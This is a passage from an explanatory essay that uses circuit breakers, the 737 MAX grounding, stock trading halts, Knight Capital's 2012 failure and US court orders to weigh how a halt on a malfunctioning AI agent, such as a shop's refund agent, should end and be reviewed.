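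This breaker would not have caught the shop's original problem. It counts errors, and a double refund produces none because the payment service accepts both payments, so the breaker would have stayed closed all weekend. If someone had opened it by hand on Friday and left the timer on, it would have let five test refunds through a minute later, possibly to customers who had already been refunded, and then closed again. A trial restart of the refund agent would still need the separate check for duplicates.

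Software breakers also usually lack the recloser's final lockout. They keep testing forever, which is harmless when a failed test means only one failed request. If each test could pay a customer twice, the shop would want the breaker to stop testing after two or three failures and stay tripped until a person resets it.

### How sure is sure enough?

These designs differ in how likely the fault is to clear during the halt, and in what happens if it doesn't. Suppose that waiting for a person costs the shop $600 in extra staff time, and that restarting with the bug still there costs $3,000 in lost refunds. An automatic restart pays off on average only if the chance that the fault has gone is above 3,000 ÷ 3,600, or about 83%. If a trial restart with a proper check limits the loss to $100, that chance only has to be above about 14%, so a small trial can make sense even when a full restart is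 too risky.

The shop would struggle to estimate the chance. Electricity companies have seen enormous numbers of faults, most of them from a few familiar causes, while the shop has seen one bad Friday. If a bug caused that Friday's trouble, the chance is close to zero.

When a restart could injure someone, engineers mostly don't calculate like this. A press that restarts correctly 99 times in 100 would still crush a hand the other time. Sending a person to check takes a few minutes, and that delay is so minor compared with the injury that the standards require it.

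### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

Sometimes the check takes far longer than a few minutes. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. Three days after the second crash, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, grounded the planes with an emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019). Planes already in the air could continue to their soonest planned landing but couldn't take off again.

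The order had no end date and remained in force until the FAA issued another order to lift or change it. It didn't list any repairs either, because on March 13 the agency had only wreckage and satellite data suggesting that the two crashes might have the same cause. It did allow special flights without passengers for storage, repair and testing, so Boeing could test a fix without the FAA releasing the whole fleet.

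The conditions for release were worked out over the following months. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) records that the work identified seven safety issues behind the crashes. Boeing redesigned the flight-control software to use two computers at once, and repeated tests of how it handled failures ran until August 2020. Airline crews tried the changes in December 2019, auditors examined how Boeing had written the software, and the head of the FAA took the new training and flew the plane for two hours. Because the FAA had approved the original design, it also brought in reviewers who had played no part in that approval. OpenAI graded its own test, without such an outside check, before bringing back its paused model.

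On November 18, 2020, the FAA lifted its order grounding the Boeing 737 Max. Levin (2020), in *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again, shares soar*, called it the end of the longest grounding of a jetliner in US history, at 20 months. Lifting the order did not automatically return any plane to passenger service, because the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020) allowed flights "only upon satisfaction of applicable requirements for return to service". Like resetting an emergency button, lifting the order permitted a restart that someone else still had to carry out.

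Operators of the 72 planes registered in the United States had to install new flight-control and display software, reroute wiring in the tail controls, adopt new crew procedures, test the sensors that measure the wing's angle to the airflow, and make a readiness flight, according to the FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020). Pilots also needed new training. The readiness flight was a trial restart for each plane, after the repairs and before any passengers boarded.

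A halt with no end date could continue just because nobody is working to end it. To guard against this, US law requires the FAA to begin a proceeding on the emergency immediately after issuing an emergency order, and to give it priority where practicable. The AI Kill Switch Act imposes no similar duty. Airlines with parked planes, and Boeing with planes it couldn't deliver, also had strong reasons to keep asking when the grounding would end. A small shop's refund agent has no one with a similar incentive to press for its return, which is a reason to give its halt a review date.

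If the grounding of the 737 MAX had expired after 90 days, it would have ended in June 2019, about five months before the FAA completed its first round of tests on Boeing's new software. The FAA could have renewed the grounding, but it would have needed to do so six times, and one missed renewal would have lifted the ban while the fault was still in every plane.

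## Why do trading halts end on a timer while a faulty trading program stays off?

The FAA kept the 737 MAX grounded until Boeing had fixed it, but US stock exchanges usually reopen trading without waiting for an explanation of what went wrong. In 2025 they paused trading in single stocks and funds 10,763 times, and each pause was due to end after five minutes. A trading firm's own software does not restart on a timer like this when it fails.

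### The US rules in 2026

The rule for single stocks, called limit up–limit down, gives each stock a band of allowed prices based on its average price over the previous five minutes. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) uses the example of a large company's stock at $25, whose band runs 5% either way, from $23.75 to $26.25. (For most smaller companies the band is 10%.) If the lowest offer to sell drops to $23.75, or the highest bid to buy rises to $26.25, a 15-second countdown starts. Trading in the stock then stops for five minutes unless somebody takes that offer or bid, or its owner cancels it, before the countdown ends.

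Most of these episodes never become pauses. Of 97,195 countdowns in 2025, about 11% ended in one.

Market-wide circuit breakers stop trading in all US stocks when the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) lists thresholds of 7, 13 and 20%. Exchanges can also halt a single stock when its company is about to release important news.

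| Halt | Trigger | Length | How trading resumes | If it can't resume on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single stock | Price stuck at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | Five minutes | Auction on the exchange that lists the stock | Further five-minute extensions |
| Whole market, 7% or 13% | S&P 500 falls that far between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. (once a day for each level) | At least 15 minutes | Auction in each stock | Five-minute extensions on electronic exchanges; on NYSE's main exchange a person may run the auction late |
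| Whole market, 20% | S&P 500 falls that far at any time of the trading day | Rest of the day | Usual opening the next trading day | Not applicable |
| Pending news | Company is about to release important news | Not fixed | The exchange or FINRA lifts the halt, generally followed by an auction | No deadline to extend |

News halts use conditional release. The exchange or FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, typically lifts the halt once the news is out, according to the exam-preparation site CertFuel. PolicyRisk's *NYSE Tweaks Trading Halt Rules for Smoother Market Data* describes the auction that usually follows on NYSE. Reopening a drug company's stock after five minutes would be pointless if the trial results it was about to publish weren't out yet.

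The other halts have timers, but a timer running out isn't enough on its own to restart trading. On NYSE's electronic exchanges, an auction must first produce a price within a set range. If it doesn't, the exchange widens the range and tries again five minutes later. A stock that is still halted at 3:50 p.m. stays halted until the closing auction.

Each extension of a trading halt makes the test for ending it easier to pass. That is reasonable for a stock, because a price far from the old one may be the right price. It would be a bad way to test the shop's refund agent. If the agent paid two customers twice in a trial restart, the next trial should not allow three double payments.

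### Why a timer suits a market

The single-stock rules came out of the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when many US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The SEC, the US stock market regulator, worked with the exchanges on a trial of single-stock pauses, which limit up–limit down later replaced (SEC, *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment*, 2019). In a crash like that one, the companies are much the same as they were an hour earlier, but the market lacks buyers.

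Suppose a fund has to sell 8,000 shares of the $25 stock immediately and the best remaining bid is $18. Without a band, the fund sells at $18. With one, its offer waits at $23.75 for 15 seconds, nobody takes it, and trading pauses. Over the next five minutes, one buyer bids for 5,000 shares at up to $24 and another for 6,000 at up to $23.50. The auction uses the single price at which the most shares trade. Only 5,000 shares would sell at $24, but all 8,000 sell at $23.50, so the stock reopens at $23.50.

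Here the wait itself fixed the problem. Market-wide halts have the same aim, which the SEC (2011) described as letting traders "establish equilibrium between buying and selling interest". A known reopening time helps because buyers know when their orders must be in. During these halts, NYSE accepts new orders for the auction and lets traders cancel or change existing ones.

The other reason for a timer is that closing a market hurts investors who had nothing to do with the trouble, such as a pension fund that needs cash that afternoon. The first US circuit breakers, in 1988, stopped trading for one or two hours, according to Charles Schwab's *What Are Stock Market Circuit Breakers?*. The 7% and 13% halts now normally last 15 minutes.

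A timer is much less useful when few people are around to respond. US exchanges are about to start trading stocks overnight, and the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approves price bands for 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., expected to begin on December 6, 2026. The bands are generally 20% wide in each direction, and a stock that hits one doesn't pause automatically. If the listing exchange decides to halt a stock, the halt lasts for the rest of the night session, because the SEC says the next session will probably have more buyers and sellers.

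During a five-minute pause at noon, thousands of traders are watching the stock, and some of them can make money by correcting the price. The shop's weekend is more like the night session, when fewer people are watching.

### August 24, 2015

The largest test of the single-stock pauses came on a Monday morning after a sell-off in Asia. The biggest fund that tracks the S&P 500 opened 5.2% below Friday's close, was down 7.8% by 9:35, and had climbed back above its opening price by 9:40, according to the summary of an SEC research note reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

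Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times that day. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reported that 1,058 of those pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that people buy and sell like stocks. Those 327 averaged more than three pauses each, while 80% of all exchange-traded products had none. Funds repeatedly reopened when the five minutes ran out, and their prices soon hit the edge of their bands again.

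A fund's price should stay close to the value of the stocks it holds, so a fund that has crashed below that value needs to rise. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*, notes that 60% of the trading pauses that day came while prices were rising from their lows. Those pauses probably delayed a recovery. They may still have protected people from overpaying when a price rose too far, though most people don't associate that danger with a crash.

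Explanations for the repeated pauses differ. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, trace the pauses to a surge in trading just as the firms that normally offer to buy and sell pulled back. ICI, the fund industry's trade body, thinks the lack of common rules for reopening a stock after a pause may have added to the turmoil. Both explanations could be true. If traders have withdrawn because they can't tell what a fund is worth, five minutes may be too short, and a confused reopening won't bring them back. The exchanges later agreed on common procedures, including the extensions.

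The market-wide breaker didn't trip that morning. By 9:35 NYSE had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed there, and the index used Friday's prices for the rest. The published index fell 5.2%, while measures based on live prices fell 7 to 8%. A trigger based on live prices would probably have started the 7% halt.

### Running for the door

People who see a halt coming may act differently before it starts. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare a market that has a circuit breaker with the same market without one. In the model, investors know that they can't trade once the breaker trips, whatever news arrives. As the market falls towards the threshold, they become less willing to hold stock, so some sell. The price then has to drop further to attract buyers, which brings the market closer to the threshold and gives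 the remaining investors more reason to sell. Traders call this the magnet effect.

Subrahmanyam had already argued in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) that traders would rush to trade before a halt, which would make prices swing more. Chen and colleagues also looked for the effect in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market got closer to triggering a circuit breaker, prices swung more, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased. This fits the model, but falling markets tend to become more volatile anyway, so it doesn't prove that the breaker was responsible.

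China's experience in January 2016 seems to fit the model, though events moved faster. A 5% fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On January 7, trading stopped about 12 minutes after the opening, and the index's fall reached 7% roughly two minutes after trading resumed. The circuit breaker had tripped on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it. Wang, Kim and colleagues studied both days in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* and also count the breaker as a failure.

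The length of the second halt may have mattered as much as the low threshold. After the market reopened, a further move of two percentage points would have locked investors in for about three and a half hours of trading, and then overnight. If price changes from one quarter of an hour to the next are independent, the risk of holding a stock grows with the square root of the time. Three and a half hours is 14 quarter-hours, so it carries almost four times the risk of a 15-minute halt (√14 ≈ 3.7, author's calculation). An indefinite halt would give investors even more reason to sell before it began.

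The US breaker tripped four times in ten days in March 2020, after tripping only once between 1988 and the start of that year. Hui Chen, one of the model's creators, found no obvious sign that the market was malfunctioning as it neared the threshold, and thinks it would probably have been fine without the halts (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). But an industry working group reviewed the same four days and concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) then made the rules permanent. Neither side has a decisive case, because four halts are a small sample and nobody can rerun March 2020 without a breaker.

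Chen would keep circuit breakers but set wider thresholds in markets that normally swing more, and would look for direct evidence of disorder instead of relying on price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* makes a similar suggestion, finding that a trigger based on volatility weakens the magnet effect. Breakers are the standard tool against panics, but Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) still describe them as "ill-understood and understudied" in *Circuit breakers and market runs*.

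The shop's refund limit could also create a small magnet effect. If customers learned that refunds stop once the agent has paid 50 in an hour, some would hurry to claim before then, and the agent would reach the limit sooner.

### Thirty-seven suspensions in a row

The SEC itself can also suspend trading in a stock for up to ten days without a hearing. In April 1975 it did this to Canadian Javelin, a company under investigation in Canada over alleged manipulation of its shares. It kept issuing new orders as the old ones expired, 37 in all, and trading stayed suspended until May 2, 1976. An earlier series of orders had already suspended trading in the stock for 14 months.

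Samuel Sloan, who owned 13 of the company's shares, sued. The SEC answered that it had reconsidered every ten days whether investors still needed protection. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Sloan in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Sloan* (1978), holding that the agency can't issue a series of these orders "based upon a single set of circumstances". The SEC could still suspend the stock again if it discovered a second, unrelated scheme.

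The Court relied first on the wording of the law, which allows a suspension "for a period not exceeding ten days". It also noted that Congress had given the SEC slower ways to stop trading for longer. The agency could seek an injunction in court or, after notice and a hearing, suspend a stock's registration for up to 12 months. The ten days were for preparing those steps. The SEC objected that they required time and evidence, but the Court saw this as the usual complaint of an agency that doesn't want to argue its case before an opponent.

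Justice Brennan, who agreed with the result, thought the Court had been too gentle with the SEC. He pointed out that the agency had used the power to keep one stock suspended for 13 years and had apparently never made its reasons public. Ten-day halts can therefore become indefinite if renewing them takes only another signed order. Short orders are also hard to challenge, because each one expires before a court can rule on it. The Court heard Sloan's case almost two years after the last suspension had ended, reasoning that the same thing could easily happen to him again.

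The ruling would be awkward to copy for AI agents. If an agency could halt an agent for ten days and renew the halt only on a new ground, the halt would end on day ten even if the bug was still there, because the bug would be the old ground. Perez's proposal is looser, since an agency could renew a halt by showing again that it was necessary. The strict limit works for stocks because the SEC has a second power it can use. A law with a ten-day emergency halt for agents would also need a second power, one that required a hearing and allowed a longer halt. Otherwise the limit would mostly help owners who were slow to fix their agents.

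### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The closest parallel in finance to a halt on an AI agent is a stop on one firm's trading program. Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed stocks, urgently needed such a stop on August 1, 2012, when its order router malfunctioned. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the malfunction happened.

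The router broke each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a feature, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had once stopped Power Peg when it had bought or sold enough, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the feature. In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code used the same setting that had once switched on Power Peg. When the market opened on August 1, the eighth server started Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it.

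The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg, but staff didn't normally read messages of that type. Knight also had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then started Power Peg too.

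A timer would not have helped here. If someone had shut the router off for five minutes at 9:35, it would have come back at 9:40 with the same code and lost money at the same rate. Pausing the 154 affected stocks would have given other traders time to think, but the router would have resumed trading when the stocks reopened.

Knight decided for itself when to return, announcing that it had removed the faulty software and would trade again the next morning (quoted in The Global Treasurer's *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch*, 2012). But E-Trade and Vanguard stopped sending orders through Knight while they assessed the situation. The New York Stock Exchange temporarily gave Knight's job of keeping trading orderly in certain stocks to another firm, Getco, and announced that Knight would get it back on August 13 (Financial Advisor, *Knight in Good Standing With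 Clearinghouses, Joyce Says*).

In October 2013, more than 14 months after the failure, Knight agreed in a settlement with the SEC to hire an independent consultant to review its software and controls. It had been trading throughout that time.

Knight's record was a good reason to want that review sooner. In October 2011, one of its trading desks had accidentally used test data for real quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether other systems could send bad orders. The SEC criticised it for preventing only "the exact problem at hand" from recurring. Conditional release has the same weakness when people define the cause too narrowly. The shop might correct the line of code behind Friday's double payments and restart the agent without adding a check that compares each refund with earlier ones.

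### What the rules require before a program trades again

Knight was already under a rule meant to prevent this kind of loss. SEC Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires brokers to reject orders that exceed preset financial limits or look like duplicates before they reach an exchange. The broker must control these checks itself and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify them. The rule sets no condition for restarting a failed program. A firm that switched a router back on without adequate checks would be breaking the rule, but it wouldn't have to prove anything to anyone first.

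Brokers can make some of these checks "soft", so that staff may release a blocked order after reviewing it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* recommends that staff record their reasons for the release and that a supervisor review those reasons separately. FINRA also wants temporarily raised trading limits to return to their previous level, and has found firms that don't make sure this happens. A blocked order therefore stays blocked until someone releases it, while a temporary loosening of the safeguard is meant to expire by itself.

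European rules come closer to requiring a halt. Under *Article 12 Kill functionality*, part of the EU standard known as RTS 6, a trading firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange. It must also know which program or trader sent each order. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, calls this essential for managing risk. But cancelling orders doesn't stop the program that sent them, so it could send new ones a second later. Article 12 doesn't cover restarting. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) has exchanges cancel a member's orders if the member can't, or if duplicates appear by mistake.

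Article 15 of RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), does cover restarts. It requires firms to limit how many times a trading strategy can run in succession. When a program reaches the limit, it shuts off automatically and stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A limit like this might well have stopped Knight's router, which averaged almost 19,000 trades for each customer order.

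Article 15 specifies who can end the halt but doesn't require that person to find the fault first, so a tired employee could re-enable the program within a minute. The shop could copy the rule and add that requirement. A second payment on any one order would shut off the agent's refunds, and the manager could restore them only after writing down what caused the second payment.

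## Why do emergency court orders expire, and does renewal work as a check?

An emergency order from a US federal court lapses within 14 days unless extended, and a judge who extends it must give reasons in writing. Judges have worked under limits like this for more than a century, so there is a long record of what happens when an order expires.

Suppose the shop's refund agent starts emailing customers' bank details to strangers. One customer can't reach anybody at the shop on Friday night and asks a judge to order the shop to switch the agent off. The judge has only the customer's account of what happened.

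### Three orders, each harder to get

The judge can issue a temporary restraining order that night without telling the shop. The customer must swear to specific facts showing that serious harm, of a kind money can't repair, would come before the shop could answer. The customer's lawyer must also describe any attempt to reach the shop. The order can last at most 14 days under Rule 65(b), the federal rule on these orders, which is reprinted in the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*. The judge can extend it for the same length again for a good reason, and for longer only if the shop agrees.

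Meanwhile, the judge must hold a hearing on a longer order as soon as possible, ahead of nearly all other business. If the customer doesn't argue for the longer order at that hearing, the judge "must dissolve" the emergency order, according to Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*.

The longer order is a preliminary injunction, which a judge can grant only after the other side receives notice (Justia, *Rule 65. Injunctions and Restraining Orders*). A permanent injunction comes at the end of the case.

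| Order | What the person asking must show | Whom the judge hears | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order without notice | Sworn facts pointing to immediate harm that money can't repair | One side | Up to 14 days, plus an extension of the same length |
| Preliminary injunction | Likely success at trial and likely harm that money can't repair; the judge also weighs hardship to each side and the public interest | Both sides, usually before all the evidence is in | Until the final judgment, unless the judge changes it |
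| Permanent injunction | Proof of the case, and that money alone wouldn't put things right | Both sides, usually after a trial | Until a court changes or ends it, unless it sets a date |

To get a preliminary injunction, a party must show that irreparable harm is "likely". In 2008 the Supreme Court held that a "possibility" of such harm was too lenient a test, as Perez notes.

The time limit on one-sided orders goes back to the Clayton Act of 1914, which Congress passed when employers were regularly getting court orders against strikes. A House report criticized "ill-considered injunctions without notice". A strike that a judge stops for three months may never recover, even if the union turns out to be right. The Supreme Court later wrote that one-sided orders should last "just so long as is necessary to hold a hearing, and no longer".

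### A fine for disobeying an order that had lapsed

That sentence comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Granny Goose Foods, Inc. v. Teamsters* (1974), in which a judge and several companies overlooked an order's expiry date. In May 1970, the snack makers Granny Goose and Sunshine Biscuits got a California court to halt a strike by their drivers' union. The union moved the case to federal court and asked the judge there to dissolve the order. The judge refused on June 4. The strike stopped, and the employers never asked for a preliminary injunction.

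On November 30 the union went on strike again. Two days later the judge held it in contempt of court and fined it $200,000, though most of the fine depended on how soon the strike ended.

The Supreme Court threw out the contempt ruling because the order had expired on May 30, under the ten-day limit then in force, before the judge refused to dissolve it. The employers argued that the refusal had turned the order into a lasting injunction. The Court answered that the employers had to show why they deserved such an injunction, and that a judge who wants an order to last must say so clearly. Otherwise the people it binds "are left to guess about its intended duration".

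The union's lawyer had correctly told the employers before the strike that the order was no longer in effect. The union had also had a lawyer present when the state court issued the order, after getting notice by phone that day. The Supreme Court still applied the time limit, because a few hours' notice doesn't give anyone time to prepare a defence.

Courts still sometimes enforce orders that have expired. Prison Legal News reports a 2019 case in which a federal appeals court reversed a contempt order because the injunction behind it had already expired. An AI agent's manager might likewise rely on an expired halt, and the agent would have no lawyer to point out the error.

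A lapse can also leave the person who needed the order without protection. The Fifth Circuit (2016), a federal appeals court, describes a judge who extended a restraining order 14 days at a time while a colleague gathered evidence. The order expired on June 15, 2015, and the judge did not grant the preliminary injunction until November 30, so the plaintiff apparently had no order in force for five and a half months.

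### Orders that last until someone changes them

A permanent injunction usually has no end date. The person bound by it has to ask a court for release, which the court can grant under another federal rule, Rule 60(b)(5), if applying the injunction in future "is no longer equitable".

In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), a Boston sheriff wanted to put two prisoners in cells that a 1979 agreement had reserved for one. The Supreme Court ruled that a party seeking such a change must show that the facts or the law have changed significantly and that the proposed change fits the new circumstances. This made orders easier to change than under the older test, which some courts had read as requiring proof of a "grievous wrong".

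*Horne v. Flores* (2009) concerned Arizona's teaching of children learning English. Lower courts had focused on whether the state was spending more on this teaching. The Supreme Court, by five votes to four, told them to consider whether the schools now complied with the law in some other way. If Arizona could show that it had fixed the violation in a lasting way, the courts had no reason to keep enforcing the order.

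The customer must therefore act during the first 14 days or the shop's agent may go back on, but after a trial the agent stays off unless the shop acts. Putting the burden on the shop is fair if the trial was thorough, but it lets old orders linger. In 2019 a judge ordered New Orleans to build a jail facility, and the order was still in force in November 2025, when the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to it. Alito (2025), in *Hutson v. United States*, called the order "longstanding and unlawful" and would have taken the case to end it.

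### The 90-day limit on prison orders

Congress set a stricter time limit for prison cases in the Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996, because it thought federal judges were supervising prisons too closely and for too long. Under the act, a preliminary injunction about prison conditions expires after 90 days unless the judge finds that the order is narrowly drawn, goes no further than necessary and is the least intrusive remedy, and makes the order final before the 90 days end.

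A preliminary injunction is difficult to make final before it expires. Prison Legal News' *Eleventh Circuit* describes a Georgia case about women with psychiatric disabilities whom a jail rarely let out of their cells. The judge granted a preliminary injunction and two months later issued further findings meant to make it last. The appeals court held that the order had still expired, because only a permanent injunction could have kept it in force. On that reading, a judge has three months to finish a case that might normally take two years. The court later withdrew the decision after the two sides settled.

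The time limit also keeps running while an order is suspended. The Ninth Circuit's *Ahlman v. Barnes* (2021) concerned a county jail during the pandemic. The Supreme Court suspended the injunction while the county appealed, so the order had no effect for nearly the last three weeks of its 90-day term, but it still expired on schedule. A timer on an agent's halt likewise keeps running while the halt isn't working.

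The Act also applies to orders made long ago. O'Connor (2000) explains in *Miller v. French* that prison officials can ask a court to end an order and are entitled to "immediate termination" if it doesn't meet the new standards. If the judge hasn't ruled by the 30th day, the order is automatically suspended until the judge does. Under the text reproduced by the O'Connor Institute, a judge can postpone the suspension by up to 60 days for good cause, which doesn't include a crowded calendar.

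*Miller v. French* arose from an Indiana prison that had been under an injunction since the 1980s. Prisoners argued that Congress was interfering with a court's judgment. The U.S. Supreme Court (2000) upheld the suspension, reasoning that an order controlling future conduct can be changed when the law behind it changes. Souter (2000) agreed with the Court's reading of the Act, but worried that the deadline might not give prisoners a fair chance to defend an order they had already won.

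Under this provision, a judge's delay has the same effect as a ruling for the prison, at least for a while. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, the halt would stay in place if an official did nothing. If the shop adopted the prison rule, the manager could ask for the refund agent's release and then wait for an overworked reviewer to miss the deadline.

### When an agency gives the order

Some officials can order a stop to an activity without asking a judge first, and Congress has limited how long those orders last too. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency normally has to sue to stop pollution that endangers people. If suing isn't practicable, it can issue its own order for up to 60 days, Perez notes. To extend the order, the agency must sue before it expires.

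The agency used this power in May 2021 against the Limetree Bay refinery in the US Virgin Islands, which had sprayed oil droplets over nearby homes. It ordered the plant to stop for 60 days and have independent auditors examine it. The company announced in June that it wouldn't restart, but the government still sued in July, just before the order expired, and the company agreed to conditions on any future restart. The deadline led the government to take the matter to court, so the refinery couldn't simply restart when the order expired.

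After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the halt in June, objecting that the department had treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that exploded. The department withdrew its order and issued another with the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt and awarded the drilling company's lawyers more than $500,000, but an appeals court reversed this in 2013 because it read the injunction as covering only the first order.

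The department lifted the second moratorium in October 2010, before it was due to expire, but didn't approve a new well of the kind it had stopped until the end of February 2011. By then some rigs had left for other countries. According to a legal study Perez cites, deepwater permits fell by about 71% and the Gulf Coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs. Perez also notes that two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A federal estimate from September 2010 was much lower, at 8,000 to 12,000 jobs, most of them lost temporarily. The moratorium's effects are also hard to separate from those of the spill, because regulators would have examined permits more closely after the spill anyway.

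Even so, the consequences could last longer than the six-month limit. A company that depends on a halted agent may likewise move its customers to another service within days, and they may not come back when the halt ends.

### Does renewal force anyone to look again?

An expiry date is supposed to make someone reconsider. Whether it does depends a good deal on what renewing takes.

In 1962 a judge stopped a strike by Pan American's flight engineers with a restraining order that ran from June 22 to June 26, then extended it to July 6 and, on July 5, to August 1. The appeals court found no authority for "indefinite, successive extensions", according to OpenJurist's *Pan American World Airways Inc v. Flight Engineers' International Association Paa Chapter*. Courts have since developed another response to orders that outlast their limit. In a 1995 decision reproduced in Counsel Stack's *70 F.3d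 1191*, an appeals court treated such an order as a preliminary injunction, regardless of what the judge had called it, so the restrained party could appeal.

The SEC's 37 suspensions in a row also showed how little a renewal can involve. A more recent series of orders concerns Louisiana's state penitentiary, where prisoners work in the fields in summer. They sued in December 2023 and asked a judge to stop the work whenever the heat index, which combines temperature and humidity, reached 88 degrees (Fifth Circuit (2025)). The judge issued preliminary orders about the conditions on July 2, 2024, May 23, 2025 and August 22, 2025, each lasting 90 days under the prison law.

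The third order came one day after the second expired. Louisiana appealed all three, but the appeals court dismissed each appeal as moot because the order was no longer in effect. It dismissed the last appeal on November 21, 2025, the day after the third order expired.

The full Fifth Circuit then voted 11 to 6 against rehearing the case, and the judges disagreed sharply about what had happened in their opinions in *Voice of the Experienced v. LeBlanc* (2026). Judge Edith Jones accused the trial judge of "gamesmanship" for reissuing an identical order without the findings Congress required. Judge Cory Wilson shared many of these concerns but voted against a rehearing. He pointed out that the prisoners needed protection for only about 90 days a year and that the trial judge had just held a five-day trial that would soon settle the matter, which it did in May 2026.

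Congress wrote the 90-day limit to protect prison officials from judges. In this case, the limit made it harder for the officials to get a ruling on whether the judge was right, because an ordinary injunction would have lasted long enough for an appeal. The Louisiana Department of Justice's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the Supreme Court to let such appeals go ahead, noting that the Court has called even two years too short for full review. The limit didn't help the prisoners much either, because they had to ask again each spring for protection against a danger that returns every summer.

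An emergency order can lapse even when the judge is still paying attention to the case. According to a ruling posted by the U.S. Department of Justice, the judge in a Florida prison case met with both sides every month during an appeal but never made the required findings, and the appeals court held that the order had lapsed. Similarly, a team could discuss a halted AI agent at every weekly meeting and still let the halt expire.

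The longest-running test of renewal comes from outside the courts. Under a 1976 law, a US national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one on November 14, 1979, ten days after militants took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents of both parties have renewed the emergency every year since, more than 45 times. Each year the president gives much the same reason, that relations with Iran haven't returned to normal and the two countries are still carrying out the 1981 agreements.

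That reason may be good enough, but the president can renew an emergency by issuing a short notice, without having to persuade anyone. The same law requires each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider ending an emergency, yet neither passed a resolution to end one until 2019. Both then voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but Trump vetoed the resolution. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in 2023 with a resolution that President Biden signed.

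Sunset clauses, which give laws an expiry date, have a more mixed record. After the September 11 attacks, Congress set 16 new surveillance powers to expire in 2005 so that it would have to review them. It then made 14 of them permanent. Later, after Edward Snowden revealed that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, the law used to justify this lapsed on June 1, 2015. Congress restored the law the next day but ended the bulk collection. The deadline mattered in 2015 because people had new evidence and a reason to oppose renewal.

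From 1976, about three dozen US states adopted sunset laws, under which a state agency closes on a set date unless the legislature keeps it. By 1990 around a dozen had repealed or suspended them, in part because the reviews took so much time. Texas still has its sunset law, and in 2019 it nearly abolished its plumbing board by accident, because lawmakers disagreed about how to reorganise the board and ended their session without passing the bill that would have kept it. The governor saved the board with an emergency order that cited the need for plumbers after Hurricane Harvey.

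On this evidence, renewal works best as a check when it requires more than the first order did. Before a judge can replace a restraining order with a preliminary injunction, the other side gets to speak and the person who wants the order has to prove more. By contrast, the same official renews a declared emergency each year under the same test, often with the same text, so renewal has become routine.

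### Thin evidence, short orders

Courts follow a rough principle here: the thinner the evidence behind a stop, the shorter it lasts. Suppose a stop costs the shop $1,000 a day. Say judges are wrong four times in ten when they hear one side, twice in ten after a hearing and once in twenty after a trial. The average cost of stopping the shop wrongly is then $400, $200 or $50 a day. If a court were willing to risk $5,600 on each kind of order, it could let them run for 14, 28 and 112 days. (The figures are invented, and only the pattern matters.)

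But the sum includes only the harm from wrongful stops. If the judge who heard one side is wrong four times in ten, the order is right in the other six. Suppose that in those six cases the agent does $10,000 of damage a day once it is back on. Letting the order lapse then saves $400 and costs $6,000 a day on average. Thin evidence is a good reason to hold a hearing soon, but it isn't by itself a reason to restart the agent soon.

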